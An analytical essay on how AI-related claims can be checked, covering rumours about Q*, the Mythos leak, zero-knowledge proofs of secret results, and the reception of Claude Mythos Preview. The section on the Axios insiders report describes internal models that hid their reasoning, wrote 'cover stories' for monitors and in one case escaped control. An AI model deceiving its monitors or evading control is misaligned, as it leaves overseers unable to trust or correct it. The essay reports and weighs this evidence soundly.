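OpenAI published its worries about GPT-2 under its own name, so critics could mock the company for them. Since 2023, some of the most alarming claims about AI have instead reached the public as rumours that nobody has to defend publicly. An unnamed source who is wrong may lose one reporter's trust, but readers never learn who it was, so they can't be warier of that person next time.

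A company can rarely settle a rumour about its own research. If it confirms the rumour, it reveals to competitors what it is working on. If it denies every false rumour, each "no comment" starts to look like a confirmation, just as buyers assumed Grossman's unlabelled box of apples was empty. Companies therefore have a reason to decline comment on both true and false rumours. A full denial would also be hard to prove, since outsiders would have to search everything on the company's computers.

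Many people can gain from such rumours. Employees who want more caution can raise the alarm without risking their jobs, and employees who own shares can hint that the shares are worth more. Investors can talk up a secret lead, and rivals can call the company reckless. The company gets attention without having to produce evidence.

### Q* and the letter to OpenAI's board

OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023. He returned four days later, after more than 700 employees threatened to quit. The board had given only a vague explanation, and people were eager for a better one.

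Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) cited two unnamed people who said that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. They said the letter was one of a longer list of grievances behind the CEO's dismissal. One of them said that some staff thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

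The only ability the source described was solving certain maths problems at the level of a schoolchild, which Q* could do with a great deal of computing power. GPT-4, which anyone could already pay to use, got about nine in ten questions right on a standard test of such problems. The source said researchers were excited about what the method might do later.

Reuters acknowledged that it had not seen the letter, that the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not reply, and that it could not verify what Q* could do. Speculation continued anyway. Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, who had founded a rival AI company that year, publicly asked what had scared Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the board members who had removed Altman.

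The Verge soon reported, citing one source, that the board had never received such a letter. *About That OpenAI 'Breakthrough'* pointed out that Reuters had two sources for its story, and that readers could accept either story without believing in a breakthrough. A week later, The Messenger's *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) cited two people familiar with the board's thinking, who also denied that it had received a letter and said it was unclear whether anyone had written one.

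Suppose a reader thinks there is a 0.2 chance that the letter exists, and that a source is three times as likely to report it if it does. One source raises the chance to 0.43. A second raises it to 0.69, but only if that person did not hear the story from the first. Two equally strong denials then bring it back to 0.2. The actual denials were probably stronger evidence than the reports, because people close to the board were well placed to know what it had received. The board also had a motive to confirm a frightening letter, because it was under attack for having no good reason to fire Altman and the letter would have provided one.

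OpenAI declined to comment publicly. One of Reuters' sources said that an internal message from Mira Murati, a senior executive, had acknowledged Q* and a letter. A spokesperson said that the message had only alerted staff to press stories, without commenting on their accuracy. When an interviewer asked Altman about Q* after his return, he called the story an "unfortunate leak", which comes close to admitting that real information had leaked. In the same interview, recounted in BGR's *Did Sam Altman Just Confirm OpenAI's Q* AI Breakthrough?*, Murati said that the upheaval had nothing to do with AI safety.

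In March 2024 OpenAI summarised a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI commissioned the review and published only the summary, so the conclusion is not fully independent. It is consistent with the accounts of three of the five anonymous sources.

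The rumour's claims about the technology held up better. Reporters later traced Q* to a project code-named Strawberry, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning model", which works through a problem in many written steps before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems, compared with 12 per cent for OpenAI's previous model. The excited researchers were right that the method was promising. But OpenAI was selling o1 to ordinary customers ten months after the supposed warning of a threat to humanity, which suggests that whatever existed in November 2023 was not an immediate danger.

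### The super-agents of January 2025

In January 2025, reports spread that a leading company, probably OpenAI, would soon announce "super-agents" with doctorate-level skills. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as booking a trip on a website. Altman was also reportedly about to brief American officials privately.

Cyber Daily repeated a claim that several OpenAI employees had been telling friends they were "both jazzed & spooked by recent progress". This is weaker evidence than Reuters had for Q*, because the friends presumably told somebody else, and no one named a test the new system had passed. The essayist Gwern Branwen suggested that staff were simply watching the scores of successive models keep rising.

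Other people speculated further, and a rumour soon spread that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. On 19 January The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Altman tells followers to "chill and cut expectations 100x"* (2025) reported that Noam Brown, a reasoning expert at OpenAI, had complained of "lots of vague AI hype" on social media. The next day Altman wrote, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." He promised some "very cool stuff" but, as Fortune (2025) reported, told fans to cut their expectations by a factor of 100.

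This denial was unusually clear because Altman signed it and gave a date, so it could be proved wrong if AGI arrived in February. He was also partly responsible for the excitement, having written two weeks earlier that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. The Algorithmic Bridge had criticized him for this a year before, saying that AI executives raise expectations and then try to calm people down once the enthusiasm gets out of control.

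No secret AGI emerged, but the milder rumour about agents was right. Business Today's *'Please chill': Sam Altman shuts down AGI rumours* (2025) noted that OpenAI was planning to develop agents that year, and three days after Altman's post it launched Operator, which could use a web browser for a customer. Operator was a fairly clumsy assistant, well short of a colleague with a doctorate. It completed 38 per cent of the tasks on a standard test of computer use, where people manage about 72 per cent.

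Rumours also persist after they have been corrected. In its report on Altman's post, Cyber Daily said the board had fired him in 2023 after hearing about potentially dangerous work. OpenAI had published WilmerHale's contrary finding ten months before that report.

### The Mythos leak of March 2026

The next case had documentary evidence. Fortune (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic had left a draft blog post about an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, in a publicly searchable data store. Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks.

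Two outside researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, examined the material at Fortune's request. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 files that had not appeared on Anthropic's public pages, according to Quartz. Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up a publishing tool and closed the data store. It also confirmed that it was testing a new model with a few customers, and called the model "a step change" and the most capable it had built.

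This leak looks accidental, though a company that wanted publicity might stage one. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) described two versions of the same post among the copies that surfaced online, one calling the model Mythos and the other Capybara. Anthropic said they were early drafts. Five days after the first report, Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reported a second leak, this time of the code for one of Anthropic's most popular products. The second leak had no obvious marketing purpose, and together the two suggest carelessness.

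Still, the value of an accidental leak as evidence depends on what the leaked document contains. Paz and Pauwels could assess whether the files were Anthropic's, but not whether Mythos was dangerous. The leaked post was marketing that Anthropic had planned to publish, so readers were seeing the company's unverified claims a little early. An internal table of failed tests would have been much better evidence. Anthropic also wrote in the draft that the model was very expensive to run, which was a reason for a slow release unrelated to danger.

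Anthropic confirmed the model's existence the same day the rumour appeared. Its official announcement on 7 April, which Axios covered, let people start examining the other claims about the model.

### What two dozen insiders told Axios

In *AI employees sound alarm*, published by Axios on 24 November, Madison Mills (2026) reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. More than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had proved difficult, "if not impossible", to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

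The claim that the companies' unreleased models are far stronger than their public ones has the most public evidence behind it. An unreleased version of Claude helped an Anthropic mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model contributed to hundreds of other proofs. Anyone with the skill can check a proof, regardless of who supplied it.

Some of the gap may come from money, though. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) describes one research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in about 36 hours. A customer using a $200-a-month plan to its limit could get roughly 3 million in the same time. Insiders may be seeing partly what a better model can do and partly what any strong model can do with ten times the budget.

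There is also public evidence about control, but it covers less of the claim. Mills pointed out that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst safety incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, calling the company a "public nuisance" (Farrell, 2026, *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models*). So at least one unreleased system escaped its makers' control in a way that outsiders noticed.

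One escape shows that control can fail, but not that it is impossible. The difference matters because a company can keep training models while it works on a difficult problem, but would have a reason to stop if the problem were impossible. Mills's sources did not describe a particular test, say how often models failed it, or name the models.

The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. The nearest public evidence concerns a released model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (September 2026) reported that it was better than its predecessors at avoiding monitoring. That makes the sources' account plausible, but a stronger model might behave better or worse than Astra.

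The only evidence of how many employees share the fear comes from the two dozen sources. That is a lot for a news story, and they would have needed an elaborate conspiracy to all invent the same debate. Their accounts can therefore establish that the debate is real, but not which side most employees are on. The two companies employ thousands of people, worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, and some of the sources worked elsewhere. An anonymous staff survey would show how many employees share the fear without revealing anything dangerous.

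A few insiders had said similar things under their own names. In September Anthropic's alignment lead, who works on making models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Anthropic had also warned investors in a securities filing, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #193* (2026), that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The filing is stronger evidence than an anonymous remark because a company can face lawsuits over false statements in it. However, companies have more to fear from omitting a risk than from listing one that never materialises, and the warning was about the speed of progress, not loss of control.

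### How the companies and the sceptics replied

Neither company denied the report in its reply to Axios. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Secrecy should not reassure the public, because a model that nobody can control is dangerous to the company using it, and perhaps to everyone else, even if it is never released.

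The timing invited suspicion because Anthropic had first sold shares to the public only five days earlier, according to the date in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). But a secret model that may never go on sale could lower a share price as easily as raise it. A commenter on Slashdot's *Anthropic, OpenAI Employees Fear Models Are Too Unsafe to Ever Release* (2026) had no such doubts, and wondered whether it still worked to call the next model too unsafe to release before every major launch.

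The complaint about marketing fits a company announcement better than it fits Mills's report. Mills's sources also accused executives of being out of touch with the risks and said they feared that profit would win over safety, which a marketing department would be unlikely to arrange.

In *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking*, Gary Marcus (2026) allowed that some of the alarm might be PR but thought some of it was genuine fear. He wanted independent scientific panels to review models, much as regulators review medicines, and companies to withdraw agents with internet access until they could make them safe. His opinion carries some weight because he has spent years criticising the industry's claims about its own products, but he had no more access to the models than any other reader. He had also long argued that such systems were hard to control, so the report supported a view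 he already held.

Parekh suggested a different motive. If governments will not slow the industry down, frightened insiders may be the next best way to do it. Someone with that aim could be completely sincere and still choose the most alarming examples. Farrell noted that President Trump had already called such threats to humanity a "hoax".

The story also grew as people retold it. Mills wrote of more than two dozen sources, some of them outside the companies, and Marcus described them as "dozens of employees". Mills's own headline said the models were too powerful to "ever" release, although some of her sources thought the problem was fixable. A newspaper had similarly turned OpenAI's uncertainty about GPT-2 into the claim that it was "too dangerous".

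### What made some rumours checkable

Each of these episodes mixed several claims, and they did not stand or fall together.

| Rumoured claim | Specific ability? | Date? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q* can do school maths (2023) | Yes | No | A far stronger reasoning model followed after ten months |
| A letter about Q* helped bring down Altman (2023) | No | Yes | Other sources and WilmerHale's review contradicted it |
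| OpenAI has secretly built AGI (2025) | Only loosely | No | Altman denied it, and no such system appeared |
| OpenAI will soon launch advanced agents (2025) | Partly | Within weeks | Operator arrived in days, with modest abilities |
| Anthropic is testing its strongest model yet (2026) | Partly | Already under way | Anthropic confirmed it at once |
| The strongest models cannot be released safely (2026) | No | No | Unresolved in early December 2026 |

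The table lists famous cases, so it cannot show what share of all rumours come true. Most rumours that go nowhere are forgotten, and people who predict a breakthrough every month will eventually be right.

The rumours were easiest to check when they named a specific ability. People could compare "it can do school maths" with later products. Harmless launches can't disprove "it could threaten humanity", because the danger might always come from the next model. A date also helps, and Altman gave one, "next month", in a denial.

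Independent sources helped confirm a claim only when they had seen different things. Reuters' two sources may both have been repeating office gossip, and Mills's two dozen sources may have attended many of the same meetings. But Paz and Pauwels could open the files themselves, so neither needed to trust an Anthropic employee.

The companies could make the latest rumour easier to check without publishing anything dangerous. According to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI published figures in the week of the Axios report showing how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved over time, and urged other companies to do the same. If companies reported these scores for their unreleased models, outsiders could at least quantify the claim that those models are "far more powerful", though the scores wouldn't show whether anyone can control them.

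## Proving a result without revealing the method

A company that keeps a model secret can still publish its output, and some answers are hard to find but easy to check. Anyone can multiply 89 by 97 and get 8,633, but someone who sees only 8,633 has to search for the two factors. RSA, a system that protects much of the internet's traffic, depends on this difference and uses numbers hundreds of digits long.

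### Answers that anyone can check

The company behind RSA once published a list of large numbers, each the product of two primes, as a factoring challenge. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) posted the two factors of a 270-digit number from that list, and said he had found them with Claude on 19 September 2026. He did not describe his method there, but any reader can check the factors by multiplying them, which takes a computer a fraction of a second. He also could not have cheated by choosing the factors first, because the company had chosen the number.

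The factors alone don't show how much computing it took to find them, because a secret mathematical breakthrough would have produced the same two numbers. Eisele (2026) explained in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* that Weis had used Claude to adapt existing software to graphics processors, and that the job took ten days and about 30 processor-years. That means roughly 1,100 processors were working at once. They were otherwise idle, according to Ivezic (2026) in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*.

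The factors also don't show that the method works on larger numbers. RSA keys in everyday use are commonly 2,048 bits long, compared with 896 for Weis's number. The anonymous monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times harder with the same method, which would mean about a trillion processor-years.

Outsiders can't tell from the factors whether an AI helped find them. When Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored another challenge number, RSA-260, Scientific American reported that he had seemingly used no AI, although Cognition's AI agent had produced conflicting accounts. A report in Slovak, kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, partly credited AI agents.

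Mathematical proofs can be easy to check if the author writes them in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. In August 2026, an internal research model at Anthropic wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that this took about eleven days and that the proof has no gaps and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone can run the checker on the proof without access to the model.

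SiliconANGLE reported that mathematicians had expected the job to take several years. It also reported that the model used several dozen agents and 6 billion tokens, and that a first attempt failed before Anthropic gave the model an extra planning tool. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of the work, because they can't tell from the finished proof how many attempts failed or how many agents and tokens the model used.

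Readers also need to check that the theorem in the file is the one they care about. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification. This check is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line, but much harder for a claim that a bank's software is secure.

A correct result can also be harmless. In November, Anthropic published work by unreleased Claude models that included a new quantum attack on mathematical problems behind some of the newest encryption standards (covered in Otto (2026), *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*). A panel of outside cryptographers found in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation against the standards themselves than previously known attacks, which were already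 far from practical.

### Attacks that run and attacks that don't

An attack on a cipher is easy to demonstrate if it takes little enough computation to run. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, with 13 of the usual 24 rounds of scrambling. Anthropic's researchers can pick a random key, run the attack and see whether it recovers the key within a few hours. They had not yet published the details when they announced the attack in July, but a sceptic could have tested it by picking the key, sending Anthropic the encrypted texts the attack requires, and waiting for the answer. Without a working attack, Anthropic would have had practically no chance of guessing the 128-bit key.

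The same researchers also had an attack on a weakened version of AES, a far more widely used cipher. It needs 2<sup>105</sup> encrypted texts, so nobody can run it. Claude found the attack in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An attack like this produces no recovered key to show, so a sceptic would ordinarily have to read the method.

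### Two balls and a colour-blind friend

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a sceptic without revealing the method. Suppose Alice has a red ball and a green ball, and Bob is colour-blind. She wants to convince him that the colours differ without telling him which ball is red. Bob holds one ball in each hand and shows them to Alice. Out of her sight, he tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the balls. He then shows her the balls again, and she tells him whether he swapped them. They do this 20 times.

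A proof of this kind needs three properties:

- **Completeness:** an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Alice can see the colours, so she is right every time.
- **Soundness:** a cheat almost never convinces the verifier of a false one. If both balls were red, Alice would have to guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times is about one in a million.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Bob already knows whether he swapped the balls, so he could have written down all of Alice's correct answers himself.

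Bob's notes would not convince anyone else, because he could have made them up. To convince the public, a company therefore needs a proof that it can publish once. It can replace Bob's coin tosses with the output of a hash function, which it cannot manipulate to get easy questions.

### Proving that a program can fail

In computing, the statement being proved is usually "I ran this program on this input and obtained this output", as *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) explains. To prove that a program has a flaw, the finder makes the program public, keeps the input secret, and proves that the run ends in a state that should be impossible.

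The proving software turns each step of the run into equations that link the computer's memory before and after the step. All the equations hold only if the run is genuine. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) describes a version for programs that hold cryptocurrency. Everyone can see the account was full at the start and empty at the end, but the transactions in between stay private.

The finder has to define "fail" carefully. A crash is easy to define, but *Antiproof* (2026) points out that a program may crash in a test without giving an attacker anything useful, for instance because the test ran with high privileges. A stronger statement would name something the attacker gains, such as the ability to read a protected file, but it would also have to describe a realistic system around the program, which makes the proof larger.

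DARPA, the American military's research agency, has funded work on zero-knowledge proofs. One result was *Cheesecloth* (2023), which used them to prove that real software had flaws, including Heartbleed, a bug that let attackers read passwords from a server's memory. Heartbleed was already public, so testing the technique on it put no secret at risk.

These proofs are slow to produce because the prover has to account for every step of the computation. *Cheesecloth* cites an earlier zero-knowledge processor by David Heath and Vladimir Kolesnikov that runs at 2.1 kilohertz, or about 2,100 steps a second. At that speed, a billion steps would take five and a half days, while an ordinary laptop gets through them in under a second.

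### Google's secret circuits

In March 2026, Google used a zero-knowledge proof for a new finding. Bitcoin and most other cryptocurrencies use elliptic-curve cryptography, in which an owner signs payments with a private key and everyone else checks them with a public key. A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public one. Nobody has built such a machine, so the owners of these systems want to know how large it would need to be.

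Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) reported in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that the attack needs either 1,200 logical qubits (reliable units of quantum memory) and 90 million Toffoli gates (the operations that largely determine the running time), or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. They estimated that this was roughly a tenfold improvement on the most efficient earlier design.

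The team had previously published its attack designs in full. This time it withheld the circuits, the step-by-step instructions for the quantum computer, because it thought criminals or hostile states might use them. But cryptocurrencies depend on public confidence, and the team recognised that an unsupported warning could look like an attack on them. The team also consulted the American government, according to Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*.

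The proof covers only point addition, the step that accounts for most of the attack's cost. For the version with fewer qubits, the statement is that Google has a circuit that

1. matches a published hash,
2. uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million Toffoli-type gates and 17 million operations in total, and
3. adds points correctly on all 9,024 test inputs.

The test inputs depend on the circuit, so Google could not pick easy ones, and any change to the circuit would change the tests. If a circuit gave wrong answers on more than 1 per cent of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most 0.99<sup>9024</sup>, or about 1 in 2<sup>130</sup>. The attack still works nearly every time if 1 per cent of the additions are wrong, so Google did not need to prove that the circuit is perfect.

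Readers can work out the rest from published methods. The full attack needs 28 of these additions, each with table lookups that require another 196,608 gates. The total is therefore 28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608), or about 81 million gates, which is within the 90 million Google announced. The attack also needs another 16 qubits, for a total of 1,191.

According to the paper, a quantum computer could break a key in about nine minutes. Bitcoin takes about ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect one before it is recorded. The zero-knowledge proof does not cover the nine-minute figure, which depends on assumptions about future hardware, such as one error per thousand operations and a control system that reacts in ten microseconds. The figure also depends on the thief having done half the calculation in advance.

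### A forged proof

On 17 April, Trail of Bits, the security firm that had tested CTS's attack code in 2018, announced an even better circuit. It published a proof that Google's verification software accepted (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026).

| Proof | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Total operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million | 17 million |
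| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million | 17 million |
| Trail of Bits | 1,164 | 0 | 8.3 million |

The firm had found two bugs in the program that tests the secret circuit, not made a quantum breakthrough. The program identifies each operation by a number, but did not check that the number was valid. With a carefully chosen invalid number, the program performed a Toffoli gate without counting it. The forged circuit actually used about six million Toffoli gates.

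The second bug let the forger erase information. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and the program did not check that these were three different bits. If all three are the same bit, the gate always leaves it at 0, so its original value is lost. Quantum gates must be reversible, so the forged circuit could not have run on a quantum computer.

Google fixed the bugs and published new proofs for the same circuits, so its original result had not depended on the bugs. But the forgery shows that when a circuit is secret, readers can miss a mistake they would have spotted in a published one. An expert would dismiss a count of zero Toffoli gates. If the forger had claimed two million instead, nobody could have told from the proof that anything was wrong.

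Every extra check makes a zero-knowledge proof slower to produce, and Trail of Bits presumed that the bugs arose because Google had left some checks out to save time. The firm could find the bugs only because Google had published its testing program with clear instructions. It concluded that such proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

### Two months of secrecy

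The circuits did not stay secret for long. On 1 June, *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) reported that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in Rennes, had published a design that needed similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Craig Gidney, who had found Google's improvement and co-written its paper, congratulated him. Schrottenloher had worked out the design from the team's earlier papers, one of which explained a key multiplication technique four months before the proof appeared.

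His design is better evidence for Google's claim than the proof, because other researchers can read it and look for errors. It also suggests that withholding the circuits achieved very little. Nobody can use them without a large quantum computer, so secrecy would only have helped if it had lasted until somebody built one.

Gidney had expected the secret to come out within the year, because announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He added that violent criminals can also learn from a proof whom to threaten. "We should just publish openly," he concluded. His first two objections apply to any announcement of a withheld finding, as the rediscovery of the DNS flaw had shown in 2008. They are weaker when outsiders lack the knowledge needed to reproduce the finding, but in Google's case that knowledge was already published.

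### Proving which model answered

Zero-knowledge proofs can also help when a company claims that a secret model produced a result. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a provider publish a commitment to a model and later prove that a particular reply came from that model. Its first purpose is to protect customers, who cannot otherwise tell whether a service has substituted a cheaper model.

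Razzaq (2026) reported in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that FlashProve can prove 110 tokens a second on a single processor for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the proof adds an overhead of 70 to 95 times. At 110 tokens a second, proving all 6 billion tokens of the work on Fermat's Last Theorem would take one processor about 21 months, assuming the research model's tokens were no harder to prove than Llama's. A large company could split the work among many processors.

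Such a proof could have settled whether an AI agent factored RSA-260, but only if the prompt was public too. Otherwise a person could find the factors, put them in the prompt and ask the model to repeat them. The company could also run the model a thousand times and publish a proof for only the best reply. And proving that an answer came from a model doesn't show that the answer is true or useful.

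### What a proof would have to state

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which systems were weak, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates. They had told the American government, which called on 2 December for a faster move to newer encryption. Both companies now plan to move their own systems by mid-2027, years earlier than they had previously planned. The expense is some evidence that they are sincere, but they would have had to pay for the move eventually.

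If the attacks require little enough computation, a sceptic could choose a key and the companies could recover it. If they require too much, the companies could in principle write a proof in Lean that the method works within a certain number of steps, and then prove in zero knowledge that the Lean checker accepts that proof. Either demonstration would normally reveal which system is weak. To avoid that, the companies could prove that at least one system on a list of ten is weak, although attackers would still learn where to look.

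Anthropic and OpenAI also wrote that the weaknesses "aren't an immediate threat to the public". No program can check that claim, because it depends on who else might find the weaknesses and how quickly everyone replaces the old systems. A program also can't check how dangerous Google's circuits are. It can count their gates, but the danger depends on when somebody builds a machine to run them. Gidney thinks that could happen within years, and puts the chance between 10 and 50 per cent.

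## How Claude Mythos Preview was received in April 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced thousands of software flaws and asked outsiders to take nearly all of them on trust. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to those who could fix them) in every major operating system and web browser. More than 99 per cent of the flaws it had found were still unpatched, so the team left out the details. The team admitted that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify", and published hash commitments to some of the hidden documents.

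The "thousands" depended on an estimate. Anthropic had hired security experts to check the model's reports before it sent them to software makers, and the experts had checked 198. In 89 per cent of cases, they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model. The team wrote that if the remaining reports were as good, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws and thousands of slightly less serious ones. But Anthropic sent its experts the bugs it considered most severe, so the 198 may not resemble the rest.

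Anthropic had no plan to release the model to the general public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, that would use the model to repair their own products. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered all of them up to $100 million of free use, donated $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised a public report within 90 days.

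### Columnists and reporters

In *The New York Times*, Thomas Friedman set aside the war with Iran to write about Mythos. He called Anthropic's decision a "terrifying warning sign" and wrote that a widely available Mythos would let every criminal, terrorist group and country hack any major infrastructure system. The evidence did not support so broad a claim. Anthropic's examples came from operating systems, browsers and video software. Schneier on Security pointed out that, without expert help, the model was probably weakest on the industrial control software that runs infrastructure, because it had seen little of it in training.

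Other alarming claims had even less to do with the announcement. *Anthropic Warns Its New AI Could Enable ‘Weapons We Can’t Even Envision’* (Small, 2026) quoted the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy on biological and chemical weapons, although Anthropic had withheld the model because of what it could do to software.

Anthropic's wording invited broad readings. Early in the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic claimed thousands of severe flaws, "including some" in every major operating system and browser, which would be true if each product had just one. Later, it claimed thousands of flaws "in every major operating system and every major web browser", along with other software. A reader of Schneier on Security accused the press of misquoting the first statement, but reporters could have copied the second.

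Some journalists looked for people who had no stake in the launch. In Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Casey Newton disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic and asked outside experts for that reason. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told him that Glasswing was "a big deal, and really necessary". Stamos expected that in about six months, models anyone can download would catch up at finding bugs. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) also thought the restriction sounded necessary.

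The experts quoted in Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* were calmer. Peter Swire of the Georgia Institute of Technology said many professors of cybersecurity saw "pretty much more of the same". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called it a big deal but not the end of the world. Stamos and Martin differed less than the headlines suggest, since both took the model seriously and neither thought Anthropic had made it up.

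### Security experts and AI critics

In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, Bruce Schneier (2026) called Anthropic's announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating the company's talking points. But he agreed with Anthropic about the problem and wrote that everyone who was panicking was right about it too. He didn't know whether the major change had come with Mythos or six months earlier, or would come six months later.

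Schneier relied heavily on Aisle's success in finding some of the same bugs with cheap public models. Readers of his blog and others objected that Aisle had made the job much easier by giving the models the faulty piece of code directly, often with a hint, whereas Mythos had started with an entire program. Aisle acknowledged this in its report, but argued that a good search system would narrow down the code in the same way. Schneier nevertheless grew more critical of Mythos. By June, he had written in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that the idea that it found flaws better than other models was "just not true".

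Gary Marcus at first credited Anthropic with "some admirable restraint" in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* He also guessed that the model was less dangerous than advertised, and argued that governments should not leave such decisions to individual chief executives. He then wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that "to a certain degree, I feel that we were played". His reasons were that public models could do a fair amount of the same work, that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models, and that Anthropic had tested it with "sandboxing" turned off, which removed the barrier that stops an attack on a browser from reaching the rest of the computer.

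The sandbox objection applies to Anthropic's best-known test, on Firefox, but not to everything the company claimed. Carlini and colleagues also described a browser attack that chained four flaws together and escaped the sandbox. Marcus could not examine that attack because the details were secret.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that the ability to find and exploit software flaws was not new. In 2024, researchers got GPT-4 to exploit 87 per cent of a set of known flaws, and Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 zero-days. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a standard security test, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus, and Newport called the gain solid incremental progress.

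Those scores also mean that the failure rate roughly halved, from 33.4 to 16.9 per cent. More importantly, the test measures how well a model reproduces known flaws from a description, while Anthropic's most striking claim was about turning flaws into working attacks, which Opus had almost never managed.

Newport concluded that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone verifies them independently. That is sensible advice about the thousands of hidden flaws, but too strict for the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug, which Anthropic described in detail and OpenBSD's maintainers had patched.

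The closest and angriest reading of the evidence was *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, by the security blogger Davi Ottenheimer of flyingpenguin. It focused on the claim that Mythos had produced 181 working attacks on Firefox, compared with two for Opus. Anthropic had given Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus had found and Firefox's makers had already fixed, and let it try each group five times. Mythos succeeded in 181 of the 250 attempts, or 72 per cent. Ottenheimer found in the system card that nearly all the successes used the same two bugs. Without those two, the success rate fell to 4.4 per cent.

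So the 181 attacks were mostly repeats of two attacks. They are still evidence of progress, because Opus succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts on the same set of bugs. Ottenheimer was right that the figure is weak evidence of how many different flaws Mythos can exploit, but he went too far when he called the public story "ALL marketing".

He also complained that the system card never mentioned fuzzers, existing tools that find bugs by feeding a program large amounts of random input. Anthropic's announcement did compare Mythos with automated testing in at least one case. Automated tests had run a faulty line in the video program FFmpeg five million times without catching the bug that Mythos found.

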